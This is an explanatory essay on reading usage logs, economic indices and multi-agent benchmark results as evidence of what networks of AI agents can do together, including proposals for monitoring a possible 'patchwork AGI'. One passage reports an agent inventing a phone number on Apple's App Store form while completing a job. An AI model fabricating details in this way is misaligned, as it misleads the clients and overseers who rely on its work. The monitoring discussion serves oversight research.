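# Economic and usage data as early signals of the collective capability of AI systems

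## Why look for AI capability in economic and usage data?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying for something. Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but many agents now work in groups, passing tasks and results to one another, and a group may accomplish things that none of its members could alone. A group's collective capability is what its agents can accomplish together, given their tools and connections. Nobody can measure this directly across all the agents now at work, so researchers look for its effects in records of how people use AI, the paid work that AI completes, the payments that agents make, and employment and productivity statistics.

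*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, illustrates the idea with a financial analysis report. Agent A takes the request and coordinates the work. It sends Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in parsing documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, computes the trends. Agent A then combines the results in a summary.

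If an evaluator tests these four agents separately on financial analysis, all four fail. B can find documents but cannot calculate anything from them, C needs to be given the filings, D needs to be given the numbers, and A has nothing to summarise. An evaluator with only these results would conclude that the ability did not exist, because it depends on routing work between the agents, which no test of a single agent includes. The example is simplified, since a good model with all of these tools could write the report by itself, but the same reasoning applies to harder jobs where different agents hold the tools, data and permissions.

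One direct way to find out what AI agents can do together is to test them as a group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with other organisations' agents, recommends putting all the agents in a sandbox, configured as they will be in use, and letting them interact over many rounds. The framework addresses safety failures, which often take time to develop and which question-and-answer tests generally miss, but an ability that depends on interaction would be just as hard to catch. To run such a test, the tester has to know which agents belong to the group. A company can list the agents in its own accounts department, but on an open network, where agents with different owners can find and hire one another, combinations may form that no tester thought of assembling.

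### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

Tomašev and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can examine it before release. Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to also take seriously the possibility of "patchwork AGI", in which general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. The agents would pass each task to whichever member had the best skills or tools for it. If no member was good enough, they would split the task or work on it jointly. The idea has a precedent in Eric Drexler's 2019 model of Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligent capabilities come from many coordinated services, each limited to its own tasks.

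Tomašev and colleagues expect a network of AI systems largely for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and this demand supports a variety of specialised models. Scaffolding, the software around a model that directs its steps, adds to the specialisation, because a design that helps in one domain can hurt in others. Shared technical standards then let the specialised systems connect. Two such standards are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links AI systems to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to communicate with each other. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the argument to collectives of agents that are already generally intelligent, such as fully automated corporations, and treats them as one plausible route to superintelligence.

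Groups of agents do not necessarily do better than single agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports that results on static benchmarks can improve steadily with team size, reaching 89% with five agents on the coding test HumanEval. On tasks that require sustained interaction with an environment, however, coordination overhead and the spread of errors dominate. Some of this overhead is unavoidable because agents have to compress what they know into messages. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that as the number of agents grows, performance rises and then falls, while the amount of text the models process grows with the square of that number.

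*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studies pairs of agents, each with a private view of a shared problem. The pairs performed worse than one agent working alone. Because a single agent could solve every problem, the experiment isolates the performance lost to coordination, but it leaves out the tasks that matter most for patchwork AGI, those that no single member could solve.

These results are compatible with the hypothesis, which requires only that some combinations of agents work on enough kinds of task. But they show that the number of agents, or the volume of messages between them, is a poor measure of what they can do. A busy group may achieve less than one good agent would. Comparisons also need to account for computing power. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) credits a group with synergy only if it outperforms the best single agent on the same total computing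 budget. Without that condition, a group that wins with twenty times the computing power may have shown only that more computing power helps.

### How an observer could recognise it

A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues propose a criterion based on what the network does: its agents routinely solve tasks that none of them can solve alone, across a broad enough range of cognitive domains to count as general intelligence. A network would not qualify if it succeeded only once by luck, or if its best agent could have solved the tasks alone. The four agents in the financial example would not qualify however well they performed, because their work covers too narrow a range. How broad the range must be remains open, so any claim that a network had met the criterion would involve judgement.

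They suggest that monitors track three things:

- the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions of agents complete
- the rate at which new collaborations between agents produce qualitatively new abilities
- the appearance of stable, heavily used clusters in the interaction graph, a map with a point for each agent and a line for each exchange between two of them

In the financial example, a monitor would record how difficult a report the group can produce, and would detect if a fifth agent with access to court records suddenly let the group assess lawsuits as well. The monitor would also track whether the same agents kept working together or dispersed after each job. Real networks would be harder to map, because owners can copy, delete and restart agents, and agents can create sub-agents. The network may also include people. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a collective a patchwork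 AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired human experts for narrow tasks but set the goals and coordinated the work itself.

Tomašev and colleagues also leave open how fast the change would come. Skills might accumulate slowly across the network, or a better orchestrator (a system that assigns tasks to agents and tools) might cause a jump in the whole network's abilities even though none of the underlying models had changed. Detecting a sudden jump requires frequent measurement and a threshold that sets off an alarm. Gradual emergence may never produce an event to detect, so they want monitors to follow trends in collective capability as well as thresholds. Following a trend requires measuring the same quantity in the same way for a long time, and most current sources of data don't offer that.

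### What is public today

Tomašev and colleagues describe monitoring inside a controlled market, where every agent would have a permanent cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner and a tamper-proof ledger would record its transactions. They present this as a framework for a future network. Today's agents work on the ordinary internet and inside companies, and almost none of the data needed for the three measurements is public.

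Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 items of information for each. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and the gaps were most common under safety and under interaction with the wider ecosystem. They list where agents are deployed among several basic questions that have no clear answer. Outsiders also can't easily count agents from web traffic, because only seven of the 30 had published stable identifiers that a website could check, and six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser. The index also leaves out systems that companies use only internally. Even a complete index would describe products one by one, without recording what they achieve in combination.

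The companies that make the underlying models see much more, but their disclosure is patchy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 criteria and found an average of about 40 points, down from 58 a year earlier. The use of models after release and its effects were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Revised criteria and newly added companies may explain some of the decline, but they cannot explain all of it, because most of the returning companies scored lower than the year before, with Meta down 29 points and OpenAI down 14.

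Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is more encouraging. It covers 13 organisations and concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and about possible effects on the labour market, although the overall picture is "scattered and incomplete". Both assessments can be right if a few leading companies publish a lot while the rest lag behind, which is roughly what Partnership on AI found.

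The main reason to use indirect evidence is that the data that would answer the question directly are missing, while data on usage and economic effects are growing. A second reason follows from the argument of Tomašev and colleagues, who expect the density of the network, and with it the intelligence of any patchwork AGI, to depend on how cheaply businesses can put agents to work. The network would stay sparse if connecting agents remained expensive, but it could grow complex very quickly if shared standards brought the cost close to zero. Observers could then use adoption data to learn about a cause of collective capability as well as its effects.

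### Indicators, and three standards for judging them

An indicator is a regularly measured quantity that serves as evidence of something nobody can measure directly. The candidates for collective capability come from quite different places:

- AI companies match samples of conversations to lists of the tasks that make up each occupation, and so estimate how much of that work AI already performs.
- Usage records show how long agents work before a person steps in, and which tools they have.
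- Researchers give agents complete freelance projects and compare the results with a professional's.
- Freelance marketplaces, public code repositories and individual workplaces preserve traces of work that AI has done or displaced.
- Some agents pay for data and services by themselves, and part of this spending is publicly visible.
- Government statistics track employment and productivity across whole economies.

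Economists call an indicator leading if it moves before the thing it is meant to show, as building permits rise before construction does. A coincident indicator moves at the same time, and a lagging indicator moves afterward. An effect cannot come before its cause, so a signal based on the effects of AI systems' collective capability can at best be coincident. A leading indicator would have to measure a precondition, perhaps support for the connecting standards. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of their 30 agents supported MCP but only six, all business platforms, supported A2A. A sharp rise in A2A support would show that more agents could work together, but not that they had accomplished anything. A lagging signal can still be useful, because it may arrive well before the consequences that people most want to prepare for.

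The first standard for comparing these signals is timeliness, or how soon after a change in capability an observer can see the signal. This is a stricter standard than whether an indicator leads or lags, because it includes the time people take to collect, check and publish the data. For example, a company's logs may show a change the same evening, but if the company reports on them only twice a year, outsiders can wait six months to learn of it.

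Noise is movement in a signal caused by something other than a change in capability. If the number of financial reports written by agents doubles in a month, the agents may have become better at the job. But it could also be that their provider halved its price, the annual reporting season began, or somebody deliberately inflated the figures. Even if capability did improve, it would still be unclear whether a group of agents or one stronger model was responsible.

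Coverage, the third standard, is the part of all relevant AI activity that a signal records. *AgentPulse* (2026), which follows 50 agents through 18 public signals, shows how badly incomplete coverage can distort a comparison. Agents with no public code repository or marketplace listing receive a zero on some measures of adoption, however many customers they have. *AgentPulse* treats these zeros as a limit of measurement and draws no conclusion from them about quality. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 published tools that agents can reach through MCP. It offers the result as a lower bound on the actions available to agents, because developers also build private tools and custom connections that no public repository lists. The missing activity is unlikely to be a random sample, because a company with an unusually capable group of agents would have commercial reasons to keep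 its tools and results private.

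## What can an observed effect prove about capability?

Suppose an accounting firm reports that its AI agents closed the monthly books of 360 clients, three times as many as a year earlier. Before the firm could report that number, the agents had to be able to close a set of books. Somebody at the firm had to try them on the work and then trust them with whole jobs. The agents had to succeed on those jobs, and somebody had to record the results. Every step after the first can change while the agents' capability stays the same.

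The middle of the chain is a simple product:

delegated output = attempts × share delegated × success rate

Attempts are the jobs on which people use AI. The share delegated is the fraction of attempts that people hand over completely, and the success rate is the fraction of delegated jobs that the AI finishes to an acceptable standard. Suppose the firm used AI on 1,000 sets of books last year and delegated 20% of them, and the agents closed 60% of those correctly, or 120 sets. This year the firm used AI on 2,000 sets and delegated 30%, and the agents again closed 60% of those correctly, or 360 sets. Output tripled because attempts doubled and the share delegated rose by half (2 × 1.5 = 3), not because the agents got better at bookkeeping. The firm may have signed more clients, or its managers may have grown more comfortable with the software.

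Changes in record-keeping can also distort the figure. If the firm logged half of its agents' completed jobs last year and logs all of them now, the reported number doubles for that reason alone. An observer who could see every factor separately would catch these distortions, but published figures usually give only the product of the factors, or just one of them.

Low usage is equally hard to interpret. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) estimates how much time a chatbot would save on each step of tasks across all US occupations, using a language model to play the part of the worker. It then compares these estimates with Anthropic's published data on the use of Claude. People were using Claude very little for 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the predictions come from a simulation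 and the usage data cover one company's product and omit tasks with very few conversations. But the paper's explanations for the low usage are plausible. Apart from limits that any chatbot has, such as being unable to handle physical objects, the main obstacles were privacy and proprietary systems. If a hospital relaxed its privacy rules, its staff might start delegating much more work to the same model.

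Even the success rate, which seems the factor most directly tied to capability, may not follow it, because users change what they delegate. Suppose a system completes 90% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, and users send it four easy jobs for every hard one. Its overall success rate is 80%. A better system then replaces it, completing 95% of easy jobs and 65% of hard ones, and users respond by sending more hard jobs, until these make up half the total. The overall success rate is (95% + 65%) / 2, which is still 80%, although the new system is better at both kinds of job. With the old mix of jobs it would have risen to 89%, but calculating that requires a record of how hard each job was. The success rate can also rise when the system hasn't changed, because users learn which jobs to avoid.

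### Completed work as a lower bound

One verified success is enough to prove that a capability exists. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent had to write the code, sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and see the app through review. It succeeded for about $1,000, of which $25 paid for developing the app and nearly all the rest for repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. No number of failures by other agents could then show that the job was beyond AI. If nobody had tried, the App Store would have contained no trace of the capability, but that would have been only weak evidence that AI lacked it.

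Completed work therefore sets a lower bound on capability but no upper bound, and the lower bound is only as reliable as the verification. The researchers documented that the agent forgot where it had stored some credentials and needed a person's help. Ordinary business records tend to omit such help and list the job as the agent's. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, so a job marked "complete" may include conduct that the client would not have accepted. When agents can search the internet, it is also hard to know whether one solved a problem or found somebody else's solution.

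A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If an agent has a 1% chance of completing a job, and 300 people independently ask for it, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With millions of users, there will be impressive successes at tasks that agents nearly always fail. A report of one success can therefore show what is possible, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to delegate the job now. Kapoor and colleagues want such demonstrations for early warning, because what an agent can do once, under favourable conditions, may soon become widespread.

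Failures would also be informative if people recorded them. No successes in 300 known attempts would suggest, with about 95% confidence, that the true success rate is under 1%. But people rarely report the jobs they tried to delegate to AI and ended up doing themselves, so economic records tend to include successes but not failed attempts. An observer who finds no successes therefore can't tell whether 300 people tried and failed or nobody tried.

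### Updating on a signal that also moves with prices

Most signals are much weaker evidence than a verified completion because they are totals that go up or down for several reasons. The sensible response is to adjust one's confidence in a hypothesis, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. It combines how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand with how much more likely the signal would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false.

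Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that the collective capability of agents jumped in the past quarter. The signal is the number of jobs that agents completed, which has doubled. Either a jump in capability or cheaper agents could cause this. Suppose also that prices fall in 40% of quarters, whether or not capability jumps. The likelihoods in this table are invented for illustration.

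| What the observer knows about prices | Chance of a doubling if capability jumped | Chance of a doubling if it did not | Probability of a jump, given the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 27% | 24% |
| They fell | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| They did not fall | 70% | 5% | 61% |

The top row averages the other two. Without a jump, for instance, the chance of a doubling is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 5% = 27%. Bayes' rule then gives

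(0.10 × 0.78) / (0.10 × 0.78 + 0.90 × 0.27) ≈ 0.24

The doubling only raises the probability of a capability jump from 10% to 24%. Checking the price list then moves it to 14% or 61%, and the move to 61% is larger than the change from the doubling. A capability jump and a price cut can be harder to separate than in this example, because developers often release a better model and cut prices at the same time, which makes a price cut weak evidence of a jump.

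With the same numbers, the probability of a jump would have fallen from 10% to about 3% if the count had not doubled. This assumes that businesses respond to a jump within three months. If they are slower, and only 30% of jumps produce a doubling within the quarter, the probability falls only to 9.6%. How strongly a count that does not double weighs against a jump therefore depends on how quickly people take up new abilities, and much of the dispute over economic signals is about that speed.

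### The comparison with the best single agent

Everything so far would apply equally to a single model. An effect is evidence of *collective* capability only if the best agent in the group would have failed alone. The quantity an observer needs is

collective gain = success rate of the network − success rate of its best single agent

with both rates measured on the same jobs. If a network of agents completes 70% of the jobs it receives and its best member would have completed 68%, nearly all of the economic effect comes from one good model. If the best member would have completed 10%, the network accounts for most of it.

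Organisational psychologists use a similar standard for human teams. They call it strong synergy when a team matches or beats its best member, and weak synergy when it only beats the average. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, applied the stronger standard to AI. They put different models into teams of four, let them discuss a problem for four rounds and took a majority vote. They measured how far each team fell short as a fraction of what its best member achieved alone:

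relative synergy gap = (best member's score − team's score) / best member's score

A team that scores 60% when its best member scores 80% falls 25% short of that member. On five standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the shortfalls ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. Telling the teams which member was the expert did not close the gap. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams diluted the expertise more. Any of these teams might look productive in a usage log, even though its best member would have scored higher alone.

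Those teams had no coordinator and no division of labour. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* includes experiments with both, in which the single agent got extra rounds of reasoning so that its computing budget matched the groups'. On tasks for a junior financial analyst, groups with a central coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time on average, against 34.9% for one agent. This collective gain of 28 percentage points came from agents researching different parts of a question in parallel. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, every type of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. The traces show that this happened because coordinators divided the work unnecessarily, assigning one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item when only the crafting needed doing.

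Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time. These experiments used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind today's best. If the pattern still holds, the advantage of a group over a single agent on any fixed set of tasks will shrink as models improve, and a growing share of what groups accomplish will be work that one agent could have done.

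Equal budgets matter when comparing single agents with groups. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (2026) compares the two on questions that require combining several facts. When both used the same number of reasoning tokens (the units of text a model processes), single agents consistently matched or beat groups, which suggests that many reported advantages of groups come from extra computing. The theoretical argument rests on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory. If *X* is the source material and *M* is a message that one agent writes about it, *M* cannot contain more information about the right answer than *X* does, so an agent that reads *M* is at best as well informed as one that reads *X*. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its input perfectly, but real models use very long inputs less reliably,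 and a group can catch up in those cases.

Even with equal budgets, "the best single agent" can mean the best agent overall or the best agent for each job. Suppose there are ten jobs, and agent A can do the first six and agent B the last six. A router that always picks the right agent completes all ten, four more than either agent alone, but each of those jobs was already within reach of A or B. This is a real economic gain, and a patchwork could become general this way, but it doesn't meet Tomašev and colleagues' criterion. An observer would have to compare results job by job to see this, because totals don't show whether the network completed a job that neither agent could do.

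Tools raise a similar problem. The agents in the financial report example needed one another largely because they held different tools. Whether such a group has a collective capability depends on whether we compare it with the individual agents, given their actual tools and permissions, or with a hypothetical single agent that has all of them. The first comparison seems better for monitoring real networks, because permissions help determine what can happen. But by that standard collective capability is common and often uninteresting, since any company that keeps its payroll and its calendar on separate systems can have some. The second comparison isolates what coordination adds, so an observer would ideally have both results.

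Economic data rarely show whether a group of AI agents did something that one agent could not. A company that pays four agents to produce a report has no reason to pay for it again to see if one agent would have managed. AI providers could rerun a sample of their customers' multi-agent jobs with a single agent on the same budget, as long as this wouldn't send emails or payments twice. Otherwise, the best evidence would come from a provider that releases a coordination feature to some customers before others without changing the underlying model. If the early group then completed more work, that would suggest coordination had helped, but changes in price and in the computing power spent on each job would still need to be checked.

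### Do tests or effects come first?

Because effects are so hard to interpret, one might prefer to rely on capability tests. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, makes that case and introduces a benchmark that compares AI's work with that of experienced professionals. It describes adoption rates, usage patterns and GDP growth as "lagging indicators" of AI's impact. Electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, because their spread required changes in regulation, culture and procedure. A test, by contrast, can be run on the day a model is finished. The tester also fixes the number of attempts, the degree of delegation and the difficulty of the tasks, which removes most of what makes economic data hard to interpret. And if people barely use AI on most of the tasks where it could help, as Wan and colleagues estimate,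 anyone who watches only usage will underestimate AI's capability.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that a model's results on other benchmarks predict its GDPval score, accounting for about 88% of the variation between models. This is some evidence that GDPval measures something stable, but not that its scores are a leading indicator of economic effects, because the result only relates test scores to other test scores.

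Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the opposing argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They separate progress in methods, which benchmarks measure well, from progress in applications, which people often wrongly infer from benchmarks. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, and much of a lawyer's work involves skills that are hard to examine. They think this bias is systematic, because the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles the complex work of a profession. Training can make the bias worse because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, a task specified precisely enough to test is also specified precisely enough to optimise for.

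GDPval leaves out much of what determines whether a capability will turn into an effect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that its tasks come with full instructions and allow no back-and-forth, and that models did worse when the instructions gave less context. They also excluded tasks that depend on personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Two of these exclusions match the main obstacles to further time savings that Wan and colleagues found. Excluding communication is a particular problem for anyone studying groups of agents.

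The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* follows economic growth, productivity and similar series. The lab chose these "direct measures of economic impact" over "more leading, speculative indicators". Using them doesn't require assuming a link between a test and the economy. If AI is transforming growth, the change should eventually appear in these series, though with a delay. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls such data "laggier and harder to measure, but generally more meaningful".

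Narayanan and Kapoor, however, do not endorse economic data as an early signal. In *AGI is not a milestone* they call it a category error to test an AI system in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs, because the answer depends partly on what people allow it to do. For instance, an AI system cannot do everything a medical researcher does unless somebody lets it run large experiments on patients. But they also reject definitions based on impact for practical purposes, because these give no way to anticipate the end of a slow process of adoption. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they describe capability thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for impact, and plan to turn their own leaderboard for agents into an early warning system. They agree with OpenAI's researchers that capability comes before impact, but disagree with them about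 whether today's tests measure the capability that matters.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, take a position in between. They expect progress on GDPval and two similar benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a very high score to imply that AI could take over whole jobs. They also suspect some scores are too low. One benchmark required models to manage 79 tools, many of which merely wrapped standard software that the models could probably have used directly. A poor score, like an empty usage record, can therefore understate capability.

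The length of the delay is also disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, as with earlier general-purpose technologies. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay that examines their argument, suggests two possible replies from people who expect faster change. The first is that businesses had to reorganise around earlier technologies, whereas AI might adapt to jobs as they are. The second is that a few nimble companies could adopt AI early and outcompete the rest. If either reply is right, economic effects will follow capability more closely than they did with electricity, and economic data will be a more useful signal as a result.

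Quarterly records for a fixed list of tasks could settle much of this, if they included test scores, prices, and the number of real attempts and successes. If test scores are an early signal of what AI can do in practice, they should rise first, and completed work should follow as more people try the tasks, with success rates in use close to the test scores from the start. If the scores overstate what AI can do, people should try the tasks, find that it fails much more often than the scores implied, and give up. Current usage data fit both explanations, because usage would be low whether people gave up or never tried. A field experiment could distinguish them more quickly by giving workers in neglected occupations permission to use AI with their confidential files and proprietary software, then checking whether the predicted savings appear.

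For groups of agents, economic signals could even reveal a new ability before tests do. A test can only come first if somebody runs it, which is unlikely for combinations that form unplanned on an open network. The first sign of a new ability there might be a finished piece of work. Evidence of such an ability would be a job that a network completed but its best single agent, rerun on the same budget, could not. If such jobs kept turning up before anyone had predicted them from tests, economic signals would deserve priority for collective capability, even if tests remained the better guide to individual models. If the best single agent could always do the job, testing models one at a time would be enough.

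## How much occupational work is AI doing?

Conversations with AI models show what people try to use AI for, including at work. Since early 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has sampled its users' conversations every few months and matched them to the tasks that make up each occupation. The resulting reports, called the Anthropic Economic Index, are the closest thing to a regular public measure of how much of each occupation's work AI performs.

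### From conversations to tasks

The index takes its tasks from O\*NET, a US database that covers about 800 occupations. Data entry keyers, for example, have nine tasks, and the largest is reading source documents and entering data from them. Claude reads each anonymised transcript and picks the O\*NET task that fits best, working from broad categories down to narrow ones. Anthropic then counts the conversations for each task, leaves out tasks with very few conversations to protect privacy, and adds up the results by occupation.

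*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) built a similar index from public data, which makes the procedure easier to inspect. The researchers started with WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used a language model to remove those unrelated to work, leaving about 790,000. The model summarised each conversation as a single request, a search by meaning found the three nearest O\*NET tasks, and another model discarded any task that didn't share the request's core skill. About 15% of the conversations ended up with no task. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which also uses WildChat, reports that 19% of work-related conversations were unclear or fitted no O\*NET activity. Some matches were also misleading, and Somerstep and colleagues found surprisingly heavy use in protective services, the category that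 includes police officers and security guards, because translation requests had been matched to tasks there.

Anthropic also labels conversations by how the user and Claude worked together. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", Claude does the task and the user sends corrections as needed. Anthropic counts both as automation and three other patterns as augmentation. In "task iteration", the user and Claude develop a piece of work together. In "learning", the user asks for an explanation, and in "validation", the user asks for comments on their own work. A few percent of conversations fit none of the five patterns.

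The economists Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, break down what a count of conversations measures:

conversations about a task = amount of that task in the economy × share of it done with AI × conversations per use

If conversations about tax returns double, more accountants may be using AI, or the same accountants may need twice as many conversations to get a usable answer. The index also reports each task's share of conversations, which would not change if better models led people to use AI twice as much for every task.

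### The index from January 2025 to mid-2026

The first report used conversations from January 2025 on Claude.ai, the product that people use directly. After a second data release in March, Anthropic added data in September 2025 from the API (application programming interface), which businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software. The November and February samples each contained a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records.

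| Sample | Claude.ai: automation | Claude.ai: augmentation | API: automation | Top ten tasks, Claude.ai | Top ten tasks, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | not sampled | 21% | not sampled |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | dominant | 23% | 28% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | 45% | 52% | about 75% | 24% | 32% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | – | 53% | fell sharply | 19% | 33% |

The last two columns give the share of all use that went to the ten most common tasks. A dash or a description in words means that the reports' main text gives no exact figure.

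The share of Claude.ai interactions classed as directive rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, which suggested that people were trusting better models with whole tasks. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the share had fallen to 32% by November and that augmentation was again more common than automation. Anthropic still saw an underlying trend towards automation, since the automation share remained above its January 2025 level, but concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of that trend. API customers delegated much more, with 64% of their November interactions classed as directive.

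Software work dominates the use of both Claude.ai and the API. In November the most common task, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of Claude.ai conversations and 10% of API records. Use of Claude.ai then became more varied. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this partly to programmers moving to Claude Code, an agent for writing software whose traffic the index counts under the API. Between November and February, the shares of API use for automated sales outreach and for automated trading and market monitoring each at least doubled.

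The breadth of use also grew at first. Early on, Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations, and by November the figure was 49%. This figure pools all the reports, so it can only rise, and larger samples push it up by catching rarer tasks. It barely moved between November and February, although Anthropic released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, during that time. The index could miss a jump in capability if the jump took place entirely within tasks it already counts as covered. As Anthropic points out, "debugging" may mean fixing a small error or overhauling an entire codebase, and the index records the same task in both cases.

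Anthropic's latest report, published in mid-2026, samples conversations continuously and now labels what each one produces. Of ordinary chats and sessions with Cowork, an agent for office work, 17% produced explanations, 15% documents or reports, and 11% guidance. These labels come closer than task names to counting finished work, but they don't show whether anyone used the documents. The main text doesn't update the overall automation or top-ten figures, although Anthropic released monthly data with the report.

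### How often Claude succeeds

Task names and interaction modes leave out most of what an economist would want to know about a piece of work. In January 2026 Anthropic added five "primitives", basic measures that Claude estimates from the transcripts:

- task complexity, including how long a person would take with and without AI
- human and AI skills, such as the years of education needed to understand the prompt and the response
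- use case: work, coursework or personal
- AI autonomy, or how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude
- task success

Autonomy and automation differ. A user who asks Claude to translate a paragraph into French has automated the task but left Claude little to decide.

Claude rated 67% of the November conversations on Claude.ai as successful, but only 49% of the API records. Success fell as tasks became more complex, on Claude.ai from 70% for requests that someone without a high-school education could understand to 66% for those at college level. Task length mattered more in the API, where success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person under an hour to about 45% on those that would take five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the API data reaches 50% success at 3.5 hours. A line fitted to the Claude.ai data declines more slowly and, if extrapolated, would reach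 50% at about 19 hours.

These figures aren't directly comparable with results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about two hours. METR gives every model the same tasks, while Claude's users choose their own, so their success rate depends on that choice as well as on Claude's capability. Users can also correct Claude mid-conversation, so success on a long task on Claude.ai is partly due to the user. And an API record is a single prompt and response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a step that would have led to a good result may look like a failure.

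### Theoretical and observed exposure

Before usage data existed, economists estimated which tasks AI *could* help with. In a widely used measure from 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors scored a task 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if this would require additional software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average score of its tasks.

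Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, an Anthropic report, combine these scores with the index. Their measure, observed exposure, is the share of an occupation's tasks that usage data show AI already performing, with more weight on tasks that people hand over completely:

observed exposure = sum over all tasks of (share of working time × covered × weight)

"Covered" is 1 if the task is theoretically feasible and appears often enough in work-related use of Claude, and 0 otherwise. The weight is 1 for fully automated use and ½ for augmentation. Suppose a clerk spends 40% of the day on a task that companies have fully automated with Claude, 20% on one that people do together with Claude, and the rest on tasks with no recorded use. The clerk's observed exposure is 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 50%.

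Theoretical exposure is 94% in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure is only 33%. In office and administrative work, theoretical exposure is 90%. Among individual occupations, computer programmers have the highest observed exposure at 75%, and data entry keyers reach 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics, are in occupations with no observed exposure.

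AI's unused potential explains only part of the gap between the two measures. Some of the gap comes from the weights. If people used Claude for every feasible task but always as a collaborator, observed exposure could not exceed 50%. Some of it reflects law and procedure. For example, Eloundou and her co-authors gave the full score to authorising drug refills, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. People may also be doing the work with another company's model.

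The 2023 scores are also out of date. They were based on the assumption that a model could take in no more than 2,000 words and had no information about recent events. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) rewrites the scoring rules for a chatbot that can plan, use a web browser and act inside a worker's email and documents. Anthropic's formula still uses the old scores as a filter, so a task that seemed infeasible in 2023 counts as zero even if people now use Claude for it every day. Such tasks made up only 3% of observed use in the first four reports, but they include the tasks where a new capability would be easiest to recognise.

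Massenkoff and McCrory varied several of their judgement calls, such as how much usage is "enough" and how much to discount augmentation, and the ranking of occupations hardly changed. That is reassuring for studies that compare more and less exposed workers, such as studies of hiring. It is less helpful for detecting a jump, which requires the measured level to be right, or at least wrong by the same amount each time.

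Claude may also do a covered task badly. Anthropic therefore calculates "effective AI coverage", which weights each task by Claude's success rate and the time workers spend on it. Data entry keyers score highly even though Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two takes up most of the day. Microbiologists' effective coverage is lower than their task coverage because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

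### What users say AI could do

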